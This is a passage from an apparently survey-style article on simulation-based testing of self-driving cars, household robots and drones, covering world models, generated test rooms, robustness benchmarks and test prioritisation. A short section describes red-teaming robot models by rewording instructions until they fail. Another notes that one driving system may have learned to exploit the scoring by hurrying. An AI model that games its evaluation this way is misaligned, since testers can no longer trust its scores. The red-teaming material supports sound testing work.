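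Gao and colleagues say that the low scores of the four research systems listed first in the table reflect unfamiliarity with the simulator as much as poor driving. The openpilot results suggest that unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation. The released version can't turn at junctions, and its score doubled after it learned from recorded human drives, before any closed-loop training in AlpaSim. Lao Siji's score of 0.91 is somewhat optimistic because its developers used the same 433 scenes to choose their training method. It came third in NVIDIA's 2026 challenge, which used separate scenes.

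AlpaSim used log replay for the other vehicles in these tests, so they don't react to the tested car and can hit it from behind if it sets off late. The scoring also ignores traffic lights. These conditions favour systems that keep moving, and Lao Siji may have learned to hurry. Gao and colleagues knew the human driver's timing for 35 of the front collisions. Lao Siji was ahead of that timing in 31 of them, typically by 2 seconds. They say their own rules for maintaining speed may have contributed.

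AlpaSim still exposes failures that simpler benchmarks miss. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that in the first version of NAVSIM, another widely used benchmark, the system plans once from recorded images and gets no feedback. DrivoR scored highest of Gao and colleagues' systems on that benchmark, with 93.7 out of 100, but failed half the scenes in AlpaSim.

Model size also doesn't reliably predict AlpaSim results. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a newer version of py123d_garage, with 68 million parameters, scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which has about 10 billion.

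Rendering images and running a large driving model take time. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the time per AlpaSim step from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds, mainly by speeding up the driving model. At ten steps per simulated second, a 20-second run would take about a minute and a half instead of nearly four minutes. At the faster speed, a million such runs would take one machine almost three years.

### Generating the view instead of rebuilding it

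A world model generates what the sensors would register next, so it doesn't need a recording of every street the car might enter. Most driving world models are video generators trained on large numbers of real drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that learned from about 21,000 hours of driving and works with AlpaSim. For each short burst of video:

1. The driving system sends its planned movement to AlpaSim, which updates the car's position.
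2. AlpaSim draws a rough sketch of what the camera should see, with lines for the road markings and boxes for the other road users.
3. OmniDreams turns the sketch into eight realistic frames, using a text description of the weather and light, and its memory of earlier frames.
4. The driving system receives the frames and plans its next movement.

OmniDreams generates 68 frames a second for one camera on a single high-end graphics processor, more than twice the frame rate of its training videos. NVIDIA describes it as a reactive environment, but only the view responds to the tested car. Other road users follow paths recorded or otherwise prepared in advance, so they don't brake in response to what the tested car does. OmniDreams can change how a replayed scene looks, for example by making a cut-in appear to happen in a snowstorm.

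### Waymo's world model

Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Because of that training, Waymo's model can generate things its cars have never encountered, such as an elephant on the road. Waymo trained the model further on driving and adapted it to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's cars use both, so video alone would not test the complete system.

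Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- Driving actions send the simulated car along a different route from the recorded one. An engineer can check, for example, whether the car could safely have continued when it actually gave way.
- Scene layout changes the roads, the traffic lights, and the position and behaviour of other road users.
- Language changes the weather or time of day, or describes a completely new scene.

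The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. Waymo says this gives the greatest realism because the scene comes from real footage. But a dashcam doesn't measure distance, so the model has to infer the lidar data from the video.

Waymo says that its model stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down, and gives example clips. It published no measurements of realism and no comparison of generated and real lidar data. It also gave no figures for how long a simulation stays stable, how much computing it needs or how many faults it has found. A more efficient version can run longer scenes with what Waymo calls a "dramatic reduction in compute", but Waymo didn't quantify the reduction. The clips show that the model can produce convincing scenes, but not whether Waymo's software drives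 in them as it would on a real road.

### Video in which other drivers react

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model that also predicts how other vehicles will respond. The model starts from one camera image and generates two videos together, one from the driver's viewpoint and one showing the scene from above as simple shapes. Movement is easier to learn from above because a metre is always the same number of pixels and vehicles hide each other less. The driver's view adds details that the simple shapes leave out, such as traffic lights. In one example, the tested car cuts into another lane and the car behind slows down without being scripted to.

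Seo and colleagues compared BirdDreams with a version of OmniDreams that had to predict the other vehicles' movements from the driver's view alone. Both received the same road map and the same unrecorded manoeuvres by the tested car. Twenty-five people made 375 comparisons and said which video showed more realistic behaviour by the other vehicles. They preferred BirdDreams in 57% of comparisons and OmniDreams in 24%, and had no preference in the rest. They also noted faults in the video they had rejected:

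| Fault, as a share of all comparisons | OmniDreams version | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as sliding or vanishing | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% |
| No suitable reaction | 19% | 11% |

BirdDreams clearly reduced impossible motion, but viewers' most common complaint about its videos was still a missing reaction. The true fault rates are probably higher than those reported, because viewers noted no faults in the video they preferred.

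BirdDreams also doesn't follow the tested car's path precisely. When Seo and colleagues gave it a recorded path to follow, the car's position in the generated video was off by an average of 3.8 metres on one dataset and 3.4 metres on another. These errors are about the width of a lane, although some of the error may come from the software that estimated the positions from the video. They were still about 35% smaller than with OmniDreams. In a cut-in with a 10-metre gap, an error of this size could change whether the cars collide.

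The same starting image and manoeuvre can lead to a collision with one random seed but not with another. This is realistic, since real drivers don't always react the same way, but it means that one successful run proves little. The comparisons used manoeuvres chosen in advance, so they don't show how BirdDreams would perform with a driving system that continually responds to its video.

### How generated worlds go wrong

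Errors accumulate in long runs because the model generates each new frame partly from frames it has already generated. If each second had a 1% chance of a serious visual error, about 90% of ten-second runs would have none, but only about 55% of one-minute runs would. Seo and colleagues reduce this problem by training BirdDreams on imperfect frame histories that it partly generated itself.

Objects can also vanish or appear from nowhere. If a cyclist disappears just before the tested car would have hit them, the system passes when it should have failed. If a car appears 3 metres ahead, the system fails because of a crash that no driver could have avoided. A tester can run a separate detector on the video and discard runs in which an object disappears for no reason, but the detector also makes mistakes, especially with small or distant objects.

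Scoring a run is harder when the simulation consists only of video. A conventional simulator tracks the position of every vehicle, so it can calculate whether two of them touched. AlpaSim still has these positions when OmniDreams supplies the images. If a model generates the traffic as well, the tester has to estimate distances from the images, and an error of half a metre can cause a near miss to be scored as a collision. The overhead view in BirdDreams could help, but it is also a prediction and may not match the driver's view.

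A model that learns physics from video learns mainly how moving things look. Seo and colleagues note that realistic-looking videos can still contain physical errors. A wet road and an icy one, for example, may look almost the same until a car tries to stop, because friction is hard to see. One of Waymo's examples is a flooded street with floating furniture. A scene like this is a reasonable test of whether the car recognises the flood and stops, but reliably predicting what would happen if the car drove in requires a separate physics model to calculate the water's effect on the car.

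### Testing without images

Many tests of a planning program don't need images. A perception error model takes the true list of objects from the simulator and adds mistakes like those the real perception software makes. It might remove a pedestrian for a few frames, move a car half a metre or report a lorry as two cars. This takes far less computing than generating images, so it suits methods that need thousands or millions of runs. Some of the stress tests described earlier used the same idea, including sensor errors among the disturbances the search could choose.

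The error rates have to depend on the situation. In the rebuilt scenes from CriticalScenes, SparseDrive detected the threatening vehicle 99.5% of the time at 5 to 15 metres, but only 71.8% at 25 to 35 metres. A model that used the overall rate of 96.3% at every distance would overstate the system's performance at long range, where early braking matters most.

Errors also tend to last, because spray or low sun usually affects many frames in a row. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance of missing the pedestrian in a given ten frames in a row, a full second, is about 2%. If the misses were independent, that chance would be about one in ten trillion.

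A perception error model can reproduce only the kinds of error that somebody has measured, so it won't reveal unmeasured ones, such as the camera system mistaking an overturned lorry for open sky. Developers also have to measure the errors again whenever the perception software changes.

Some driving systems go directly from images to a planned path and have no object list to alter. For these systems, *FlowSim* (2026) predicts the internal features that the driving system would have calculated from the next image, without generating the image. In one test, FlowSim changed a recording so that a car ahead drove on instead of stopping at a red light, and it continued to produce plausible features for 5.5 seconds. The driving system's outputs agreed with the reference at least as well with FlowSim as with image-based simulation, and FlowSim ran much faster. But it learns the features of one image-processing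 network, so developers would probably have to retrain it whenever they changed that network.

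## Generating test tasks and surroundings for robots and drones

Testers of household robots have to generate tasks as well as surroundings, because the robot's job changes with every request. A self-driving car has much the same job in every test, which is to follow a route without hurting anyone.

Robots also have no shared set of rules. Traffic law requires a car to stop at a red light, but no law specifies where a mug belongs or whether a robot may reach across somebody's plate, so the tester has to write a failure criterion for each task.

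Robots also differ from cars in that they must touch objects to do almost anything useful, whereas a car should touch only the road. The simulator has to calculate weight, grip and friction for everything the robot handles, and a small error can change whether the robot holds a mug or drops it.

Exposure data are scarce too. Car fleets have recorded enough traffic for researchers to estimate how often cut-ins happen, but nobody has comparable records of how often mugs stand near the edge of a counter or toddlers walk under a robot's arm. Most robot tests are therefore designed to find faults rather than estimate failure rates. They vary the room, the objects in it, the wording of the request and what people nearby are doing.

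### A room for every branch of the task

Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch the pair of shoes that matches the colour of a cup. There are yellow, red and green pairs, and if none matches, the robot should bring the red pair. If the robot can't perceive green, it will still choose correctly when the cup is yellow, red or black, so only a room with a green cup exposes the fault.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *LogicEnvGen* to explain why ordinary generated rooms make poor tests. The robot passes in rooms from Holodeck, an earlier system that furnishes rooms from a text description, because Holodeck is designed to make rooms realistic, and a realistic room doesn't need a green cup. Even if a generator chose the cup's colour at random from yellow, red, green and "other", a set of five rooms would have no green cup about 24% of the time.

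LogicEnvGen instead works out which facts would change what the robot should do, and builds rooms to cover them. One of its tasks is to tidy a living room. A doll goes in the red box and any other toy in the white one, a book goes on the sofa, and the robot should clean a stain with wet wipes or, if there are none, with a mop. The method works like this:

1. A language model splits the task into independent parts, here the toy, the book and the stain.
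2. For each part, it writes a decision tree. The toy has three branches (doll, other toy, no toy), while the book and the wipes have two each.
3. A program combines the branches, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 situations, and keeps a small set that includes every branch at least once. Three rooms are enough.
4. For each remaining situation, the language model chooses the rooms, the objects and relations such as "on top of". A constraint solver then calculates positions that satisfy these relations without letting objects float or overlap.

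The solver matters because language models are bad at choosing coordinates. When Wang and colleagues had the model place the objects itself, the rooms passed about 32% of the physical checks, down from 100% with the solver.

To measure how many faults the rooms reveal, they wrote one correct and three faulty robot programs for each household task in their test set. One faulty program might try to take an apple from the fridge without opening the door. Another might pick up a book it should clean, then stop without cleaning it, and a third might have no plan for a room without wipes. The table shows results for all methods using the language model DeepSeek-v3.2. CoT prompts the model to reason step by step about what to test, and IFG prompts it for varied ideas before it writes the tests.

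| Method | Branches covered | Faulty programs found, of 150 | Simulation time per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-Design | 37% | 31 | 14 min |
| Holodeck | 37% | 37 | 15 min |
| CoT | 73% | 99 | 36 min |
| IFG | 92% | 134 | 98 min |
| LogicEnvGen | 99% | 139 | 51 min |

LogicEnvGen found almost four times as many faults as Holodeck but used more than three times as much simulation time. It found only five more faults than IFG, a difference that could easily be chance, but took about half the time. On a second set of simpler tasks, such as moving an apple from a table to a sofa, LogicEnvGen found 95.7% of the faults and IFG found 95.0%. Holodeck's share rose to 72.7%, because simpler tasks have fewer branches that could go untested in an ordinary room.

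Including every branch once is the strength 1 coverage described earlier, so the method can miss faults that need two conditions together. For example, a robot might handle a doll and a book separately but drop one to pick up the other, and the three rooms may never contain both. When Wang and colleagues built rooms for all the combinations, they found only two more faults. The method therefore seems to miss few faults in these 150 programs, but most of the planted faults affected a single situation, the kind it is best at finding.

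The experiments also tested less than the green cup example suggests. The robots were behaviour trees, which are programs made of conditions and actions, and a text-based simulator computed the result of each action. The tests could therefore reveal a missing step in a robot's plan, but not whether its camera would recognise a colour or its gripper would hold a shoe.

A language model can also leave a branch out of the tree, and then no room will test it. In one check, three models identified the relevant conditions correctly 87% to 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues say the method is poorly suited to tasks with a strict order, such as following a recipe, and to open-ended settings where conditions are vague or vary continuously, like how wet a floor is.

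### Working backwards from a behaviour

A tester can also start with what the robot does and ask what might have caused it. *ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for driving and robot arms. Given the behaviour "the car stopped abruptly", a language model might suggest that an ambulance was approaching from behind. The model checks whether the cause is plausible, then chooses objects the simulator supports, along with their properties, such as a siren that is on. Next it writes the order in which events must happen, and a solver finds positions and speeds that produce it.

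Because the tester has built the situation around a behaviour, they already know roughly what the system under test should do, an advantage that the paper's diversity scores don't measure. This expectation isn't a complete failure criterion, since slowing down and pulling over might be just as good as stopping.

The method can also change one cause and keep everything else the same. For example, Nguyen and colleagues simulated a car ahead that stops with its brake lights off, which shows whether a driving system detects the shrinking gap or just reacts to brake lights. They also simulated GPS jamming and a distracted driver who doesn't move when the traffic light turns green.

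About 80% of ReGen's attempts to generate driving scenarios succeeded. ReGen compares its results with those of ChatScene, another method based on language models, in four types of traffic situation. When there was an obstacle after a turn, the tested cars crashed in 83% of ReGen's runs and 70% of ChatScene's. In each of the other three situations, the two methods' crash rates were within two percentage points of each other.

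For robot arms, Nguyen and colleagues took ten existing skills, such as opening a door or turning on a tap, and tried to create five settings for each, which gave them 38 usable settings. For example, the robot might open the door to let in a pet, air the room or collect a delivery. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity of the written descriptions, and the score rose from 0.55 for the original ten tasks to 0.66.

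The higher score is weak evidence of how varied the tests are for the arm. Only the robot could move in the simulator used for these tasks, so the pet is a motionless dog outside the door. The arm makes much the same movement whether it is airing the room or letting in the dog. A dog that pushed through as soon as the door opened would be a much better test, because the robot would have to avoid hitting it.

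ReGen can only generate scenarios with objects that the simulator supports. If the language model suggests a fallen tree on the road and the simulator has no tree, ReGen discards the suggestion. The simulator also doesn't calculate temperature, so ReGen can represent a thawing vegetable only as an object under the tap.

### Generating whole homes and cities

Testers need many different rooms to tell whether a robot can find a mug in unfamiliar kitchens or only in one it has learned. *SAGE* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that builds rooms from a request such as "pick up a bowl and place it on the table". The agent creates an empty room, generates 3D objects from text and places them. One program checks images of the room for missing or badly placed objects. Another loads the room into NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, a physics simulator, after every change and measures whether anything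 moves. If a lamp topples or two objects collide, the agent tries another position or a smaller object.

SAGE can then produce variants by moving the important objects, changing their shape or material, or replacing the rest of the room. Xia and colleagues built it to train robots, but testers can also use its rooms if they keep them out of the training data. The physics check helps testing because without it, a mug that slides off a table before the robot arrives would count as the robot's failure.

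A stable room can still have unrealistic physics because a vision-language model estimates each object's height and mass. If it gave a cast-iron pan the mass of a plastic one, the pan would be too easy to lift. The stability check also shows only that objects stay put when nobody touches them. Real cupboards contain stacks that collapse when someone takes the bottom bowl, so a tester would need to add such stacks deliberately.

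Tests of delivery robots need outdoor spaces as well as indoor ones. *Virtual Community* (2025) describes a platform that builds both from real map data and fills them with simulated residents who have their own routines, so testers can place robots among them.

The number of generated rooms or tasks doesn't show how much they add to a test. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared three task generators. They measured how much the written task descriptions differed, and they trained a world model on the robot's recorded movements to see how hard the movements were to predict. RoboGen did well on description variety, but GenSim and BBSEA produced more varied movements. A tester who looked only at the descriptions could therefore pick the generator with the least varied movements.

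Chen and colleagues also used vision-language models to judge whether the scenes were realistic and whether the robot had completed its task. They report that these judgements mostly agreed with people's, but that the agreement depended heavily on the model. In a comparison on ten tasks from each of two generators, some models' realism scores ran in the opposite direction to the human scores. Testers should check any automatic judge against human judgements before relying on it.

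### Small changes that break trained robots

The robot programs in LogicEnvGen had explicit rules, but many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models have no decision tree to inspect, so testers often start with a task the robot can already do and change one detail.

LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, is a common starting point. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) varied seven things: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the sensor noise. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%, and the models were especially sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting position. A tester could detect a drop this large in 20 runs, where they would expect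 19 successes before the change and fewer than six after it.

Changing one detail at a time helps identify the cause of a failure. If a robot fails only when the camera moves, it has probably learned where a bowl usually appears in the image rather than how to locate it. *VLATest* (2024) instead uses a fuzzer to generate random scenes with different objects, lighting and camera positions. These scenes can reveal failures caused by combinations of changes, which a one-at-a-time test misses, but the tester then has to find out which changes mattered.

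The models tested in *LIBERO-Plus* performed well when instructions were reworded, but this result is misleading because further tests showed that they tended to ignore the instructions. A robot that ignores instructions is unaffected by new wording, and it can still succeed if each training scene was always paired with the same task, because it can then infer the task from the image alone.

Testers therefore need some changes that shouldn't affect what the robot does, such as moving a lamp or saying "grab" instead of "pick up", and others that should, such as asking for the plate instead of the bowl. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) includes the second kind. Models with success rates above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0% in its hardest conditions. They kept reaching for an object after testers replaced it with something else, and they behaved the same way when the instruction was nonsense.

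These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. The method will still be useful for them, because a robot can score highly on a fixed set of scenes by memorising them, without understanding the task. A later section covers whether success in simulation predicts success on a real robot.

### Attacking the robot with words

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Testers can do this to a robot that follows instructions by rewording the request. A vision-language model generates several requests for the same task from an image of the scene, and the simulator runs the robot with each one. The tester then gives the model the requests that caused failures and asks for more like them. This method searches over wordings instead of numerical values such as gaps and speeds.

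Standard benchmarks usually include only a few versions of each request, and those tend to be short and direct. Someone at home might instead say "could you get that thing off the stove before it boils over?", which requires the robot to work out what "that thing" is and why the request is urgent. *Embodied Red Teaming* (2024) used vision-language models to write test instructions and found that leading robot models failed or behaved unsafely on them.

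When testers reword a request, they have to keep its meaning, or a failure may be their fault rather than the robot's. If there is one mug, "Bring me the mug" has one correct result, but a glass would also satisfy "I need something to drink from". The easiest way to make a robot fail is to ask for something unclear, so somebody should check the requests that cause failures, particularly after several rounds of search.

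### Hazards that nobody mentions

A clear, harmless instruction can be dangerous to carry out in some surroundings. In *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models detect such hazards when planning a household robot's actions. In one scenario, someone asks the robot to boil water in a kettle while a live wire lies on the floor nearby. The safe plan is to unplug the wire before filling the kettle and switching it on.

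The language model GPT-4o generated about 4,000 scenarios in a formal planning language, which describes what is true at the start, what each action requires and what it changes. A planning program discarded scenarios with no valid solution, which left about 1,400. Two reviewers then checked each of these and rejected any they disagreed about, leaving 942. A little over half of those are openly harmful requests, such as dropping a heavy vase on a glass table, and the rest contain hidden hazards like the wire.

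Son and colleagues tested 13 language models. Twelve refused at least 82% of the harmful requests, and all 13 accepted every harmless one. The models found it much harder to plan around the hidden hazards. The table shows how the two best models and one smaller model did.

| Model | Refused harmful requests | Safe, complete plans for hidden hazards |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.3% | 44.75% |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 41.75% |
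| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.1% | 0% |

The smallest of these models would have ranked first on a test that checked only refusals, but it couldn't produce a single safe plan.

The most common error was leaving out a necessary step, which accounted for 34 of the 55 percentage points in o1's failure rate. Another 12 points came from mistakes in the planning language itself, which are weak evidence of whether a model understands danger. Excluding them raises o1's success rate to about 51%. The test was easier than a real kitchen in one way, because the available actions included the one that removes the hazard, such as unplugging the wire, whereas a robot at home would have to think of it. The models tested are now old, so their low scores are better evidence that the test is demanding than of what current models can do.

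These plans ran in a symbolic executor, a program that keeps a list of facts and updates it after each action. It can detect that the robot switched on the kettle before making the wire safe, but it doesn't simulate electricity or a robot stepping on the wire. Son and colleagues therefore also tried to recreate some scenarios in iGibson, a 3D simulator of homes. They had to leave out every scenario that needed an action iGibson didn't support, and they built several of the others by hand.

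This probably removed some of the most interesting hazards. Son and colleagues had defined new actions, such as taking foil off food before microwaving it, because the standard ones, such as grasping and opening, couldn't express certain risks. The excluded scenarios stayed in the benchmark, but they could test only a written plan, and a robot could plan to remove the foil and still leave some behind. Adding foil to a 3D simulator means modelling how it tears, how the robot grips it and what happens if a piece stays on the plate.

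A robot can follow a plan that avoids every listed hazard and still complete its task unsafely. For example, a robot arm might deliver a mug but knock into someone on the way. Testers therefore have to check the robot's movements as well as its plan.

### Writing the people in a warehouse

A warehouse robot spends much of its time avoiding people, and their behaviour depends on where they are. Someone in a warehouse might stop to sort packages or step back from a shelf with a box in their arms. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used GPT-4.1 to invent such behaviour for tests of a wheeled robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics. Their method, RVSG, works in a loop:

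1. The model receives a labelled overhead image of the simulated warehouse, a grid of possible positions, the robot's route and a requirement that it should try to make the robot break.
2. It describes a situation, gives two workers tasks and turns the tasks into paths across the grid.
3. The simulator runs the robot and the workers, who can react to the robot and to each other.
4. The model receives everyone's positions and a score for how badly the robot did, and revises the workers' paths. It does this four times.
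5. The model then receives its earlier situations and writes a different one, until there are ten.

Wu and colleagues compared RVSG with a version that had neither simulator feedback nor a record of earlier situations. The table shows the results when the requirement was to avoid collisions. Distance is the robot's average distance to the nearest object over the run, and collisions are those in which the robot ran into a person.

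| Route | Distance without feedback | Distance with RVSG | Collisions without feedback | Collisions with RVSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 m | 0.7 m | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.7 m | 0.8 m | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 m | 0.4 m | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 3.4 m | 1.4 m | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 m | 1.5 m | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback clearly helped the model bring people closer to the robot. The collision counts are harder to interpret because Route 3 is only about 9 metres long, so its eight collisions presumably include repeated contact with the same person. The average distance is also an odd score for finding collisions. A worker who walks beside the robot the whole way scores better than one who steps out from behind a shelf once, though the second is probably a more useful test. Scoring by the smallest distance during the run would favour the sudden step.

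RVSG was less effective at slowing the robot down. When the requirement was to arrive promptly, journeys took only 2% to 7% longer than with the version without feedback.

Here too, varied descriptions did not always produce varied movement. RVSG's written situations were more diverse on every route and for all three requirements, which also included driving smoothly. But the recorded movements of the robot and the people were more diverse in only seven of the 15 comparisons, and in none of the five that concerned collisions. Once the model had found a way to get people into the robot's path, it seems to have kept using it under new descriptions.

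The distances and diversity scores don't show whether real warehouse staff would behave this way. The model is instructed to cause a failure, so it may describe a worker as checking stock but give that worker a path straight at the robot. PAL Robotics could compare the paths with recordings from real warehouses, or ask staff to pick out any that look wrong.

### Placing obstacles for drones

Drone testers often care less about what an obstacle is than where it is. A typical test gives the drone a route and places a few boxes near it, and a search then rearranges the boxes:

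1. Fly the route in simulation and record the drone's smallest distance from any box.
2. Move, turn or resize one box slightly and fly again.
3. Keep the change if the drone came closer, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the drone hits a box, breaks its safety margin or uses up the test budget.

The boxes have to be taller than the drone's permitted altitude, or it could fly over them. The search can create a layout that no drone could pass. Suppose a drone is half a metre wide and must stay 1.5 metres from everything. It needs a gap of at least 3.5 metres to fly between two boxes. If the gap is narrower and there is no way round, the drone should stop or turn back, and the tester shouldn't count that as a failure. A route-planning program that has the complete map can check whether a safe route exists.

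*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for UAVs in the Neighborhood of Real Flights* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) presents SURREALIST, a method that generates simulated drone tests from the log of a real flight, because tests with boxes in an empty field may have little in common with the flights a drone actually makes. SURREALIST first adjusts the simulation until the simulated drone flies as the real one did, then gradually changes the conditions to look for problems. In the experiments, the drone flew unstably under conditions similar to those of a recorded flight, and some of the altered tests ended in crashes.

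Starting from a real flight makes a failure harder to dismiss as unrealistic, because the tester can say how little had to change to cause it. It also limits the search to places where somebody has already flown. If a drone's logs come only from open farmland, testers would need a different starting point to test it among cranes and washing lines.

The same layout can also produce different results, for example when the drone hesitates between passing a box on the left and on the right. RVSG had this problem with the warehouse robot. When Wu and colleagues ran its most effective collision scenarios 30 times each, the number of collisions had a standard deviation of 5.6. If a drone crashes in three out of ten flights through a layout, a single flight will miss the fault 70% of the time, and five flights will all miss it 17% of the time. A search that flies each layout once may therefore discard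 a dangerous one because the drone happened to get through.

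## Choosing which scenarios to run on a limited budget

Developers keep the scenarios they have written, recorded or found by searching, and the library soon takes longer to run than the time between software releases. Suppose it holds 200,000 scenarios that take two minutes each. Fifty simulators can run 18,000 of them, or 9%, in a 12-hour night. If the tester runs each one five times because results vary, the share drops below 2%.

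Regression testing means rerunning tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. Rerunning every test can be slow for ordinary software, and it is slower for driving, where one test can take several minutes rather than milliseconds or seconds. Engineers can run only the tests relevant to a particular change, permanently remove redundant tests, or run the most useful tests first. The order matters even when there is time to run everything. If one test in a suite of 1,000 fails and each takes five minutes, a single simulator running them in random order takes about 42 hours on average to reach the failure.

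### Ranking by failure chance or by expected harm

The best test to run next is likely to reveal a failure that would be serious and common on the road. It should also use little of the budget and differ from the tests already chosen. Five scenarios with illustrative numbers show how these aims conflict.

| Scenario | Chance that the new version fails | Encounters per million miles | Harm per failure | Expected harm per million miles | Minutes to run |
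|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag blows across the lane | 20% | 100 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Mattress lies in the lane | 10% | 5 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| School bus stops to load children | 4% | 200 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Child runs out from between parked vehicles | 3% | 20 | 100 | 60 | 2 |
| Car cuts in with a short gap | 1% | 500 | 20 | 100 | 4 |

Expected harm is the product of the chance, the number of encounters and the harm. The chance is the tester's estimate before the run. Harm is an average on a scale where a minor injury scores 1. Driving past a stopped school bus scores only 5 because it usually hurts nobody.

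The table lists the scenarios in order of failure chance. Ranking them by expected harm almost reverses the order, putting the cut-in first, followed by the child, the bus, the bag and the mattress. With six minutes available, a tester following the first order would run the bag, the mattress and the child, skipping the bus because it doesn't fit in the time left, while a tester following the second would run the cut-in and the child. The first tester can expect about eight times as many failures (0.33 against 0.04), but the second tests situations with nearly twice the expected harm (160 against 90). Ranking by failure chance suits early development, when engineers want to find bugs to fix, and ranking by expected harm is better before a release.

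Dividing expected harm by running time changes the order again. The child scenario comes first, and the bus scenario drops from third to last because it takes a long time to run, since the car has to wait until the children have boarded.

All these rankings depend on rough estimates. If the cut-in's chance of failure were 0.3% instead of 1%, its expected harm would fall from 100 to 30 and it would drop from first to third. A high chance of failure can also be misleading. A scenario that fails every time because of a known, unfixed fault would top the first list, but engineers would learn nothing from running it again.

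The value of a test also depends on the results of other tests. Suppose the library has a second scenario in which a child runs out from behind a lorry. The car has a 3% chance of failing each one and a 2.5% chance of failing both. If the car passes the first, its chance of failing the second drops to about 0.5%, and the expected harm of the second drops from 60 to 10. The tester should update the ranking after each result, or at least after each batch.

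### Predicting a test's result before running it

A developer with thousands of past results can train a classifier to estimate the chance that a vehicle will fail a new test. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) presents SDC-Scissor, which does this for lane keeping. Each test is a single flat road on a sunny day, and the car fails if it leaves its lane. SDC-Scissor calculates features of the road's shape, and a model trained on earlier runs uses them to predict whether the car will fail. The tester then skips the roads the car is predicted to pass.

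Road shape is a sensible predictor because it limits how fast a car can go. One of the two driving programs in the study takes each bend at the highest speed that friction allows,

v = √(μrg),

where μ is the friction coefficient, r is the radius of the bend and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ at 0.8, that is about 20 m/s for a 50-metre radius and 12.5 m/s for a 20-metre radius. If the tester has set μ too high, the car will enter tight bends too fast, and a classifier can learn this from the failures.

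The tool's logistic model, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, classified 70% of tests correctly. It identified 80% of the failing tests, and 65% of the tests it selected failed. These figures imply that the car failed on nearly half the roads. Out of 1,000 tests with about 475 failures, the model would select 585, including 380 of the failures, and miss the other 95.

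A mature driving system fails far less often. If only 10 tests in 1,000 failed and the model had the same error rates, it would select about 394 tests, catching 8 of the failures and missing 2. That would still save 60% of the simulation time, but only 2% of the selected tests would fail.

Birchler and colleagues also found that a model trained on one driving program did worse at predicting the failures of the other. They did not have successive versions of either program, so they could not test whether predictions stay accurate after a software update, which is the case release engineers care about most. A small update probably changes less than replacing the whole program, but a classifier trained on the old version can only reflect that version's weaknesses.

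### Putting different tests first

SDC-Prioritizer, presented in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (2021), uses an evolutionary search to order tests so that short-running tests with dissimilar roads come early. It does not predict which tests will fail.

One version of SDC-Prioritizer combines how different the roads are and how long the tests take into a single score, so someone has to decide how much extra running time a more unusual road justifies. The other treats difference and running time as separate goals and searches for test orders where neither can be improved without worsening the other. This second version found faults sooner and with less running time than the single-score version or the baselines. Calculating the order took negligible time compared with running the simulations.

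Ordering scenarios by how much they differ from each other is less likely to become outdated after an update, because it doesn't depend on the new version failing where the old one did. But the tester has to decide which differences count. SDC-Prioritizer compares road features, so it would treat two scenarios with identical roads as duplicates even if one road had a school bus on it and the other was empty.

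Testers can also group similar scenarios and run one or two from each group. A method presented at SANER (2026), a software engineering conference, does this for roads, then ranks the representatives by the complexity of their shape, their driving difficulty and past failures. It substantially reduced redundant tests while keeping the scenarios diverse. Here too, the results depend on how well the scenarios are described. If the car fails on one road because of a shadow, a test on another road in the group without that shadow will miss the failure.

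### Screening with a cheaper simulator

A tester can run the whole library in a fast, simple simulator, then use a slower, more accurate simulator only for the scenarios that look dangerous. Running 10,000 scenarios in the slower simulator at five minutes each takes 833 hours. Screening them in the fast one at five seconds each takes 14 hours, and rerunning the tenth that look most dangerous in the slower one takes another 83, for a total of 97 hours. A surrogate model, like those used in Bayesian optimisation, can screen scenarios even faster.

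A simple simulator can leave out whatever causes the failure. Birchler and colleagues describe three levels of simulation detail. Abstract models represent little more than signals and basic movements. Rigid-body simulators treat a car as a solid object that can't bend, while soft-body simulators calculate how it deforms and how its mass is distributed. They chose soft-body simulation because they consider rigid-body physics too coarse for critical situations such as crashes. A simulator that gives the planning program a perfect list of objects leaves out errors in detecting them, so it will rate a cut-in as safe even if low sun would hide the other car from the camera.

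Running a random sample of the rejected scenarios in full gives some protection. If the tester runs 300 of the 9,000 rejected and none fails, the formula from the mileage calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the 9,000 would fail, which could still mean nearly 90 failures. If several in the sample do fail, the tester should find out what they have in common before trusting the screen again.

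### Counting faults instead of failed runs

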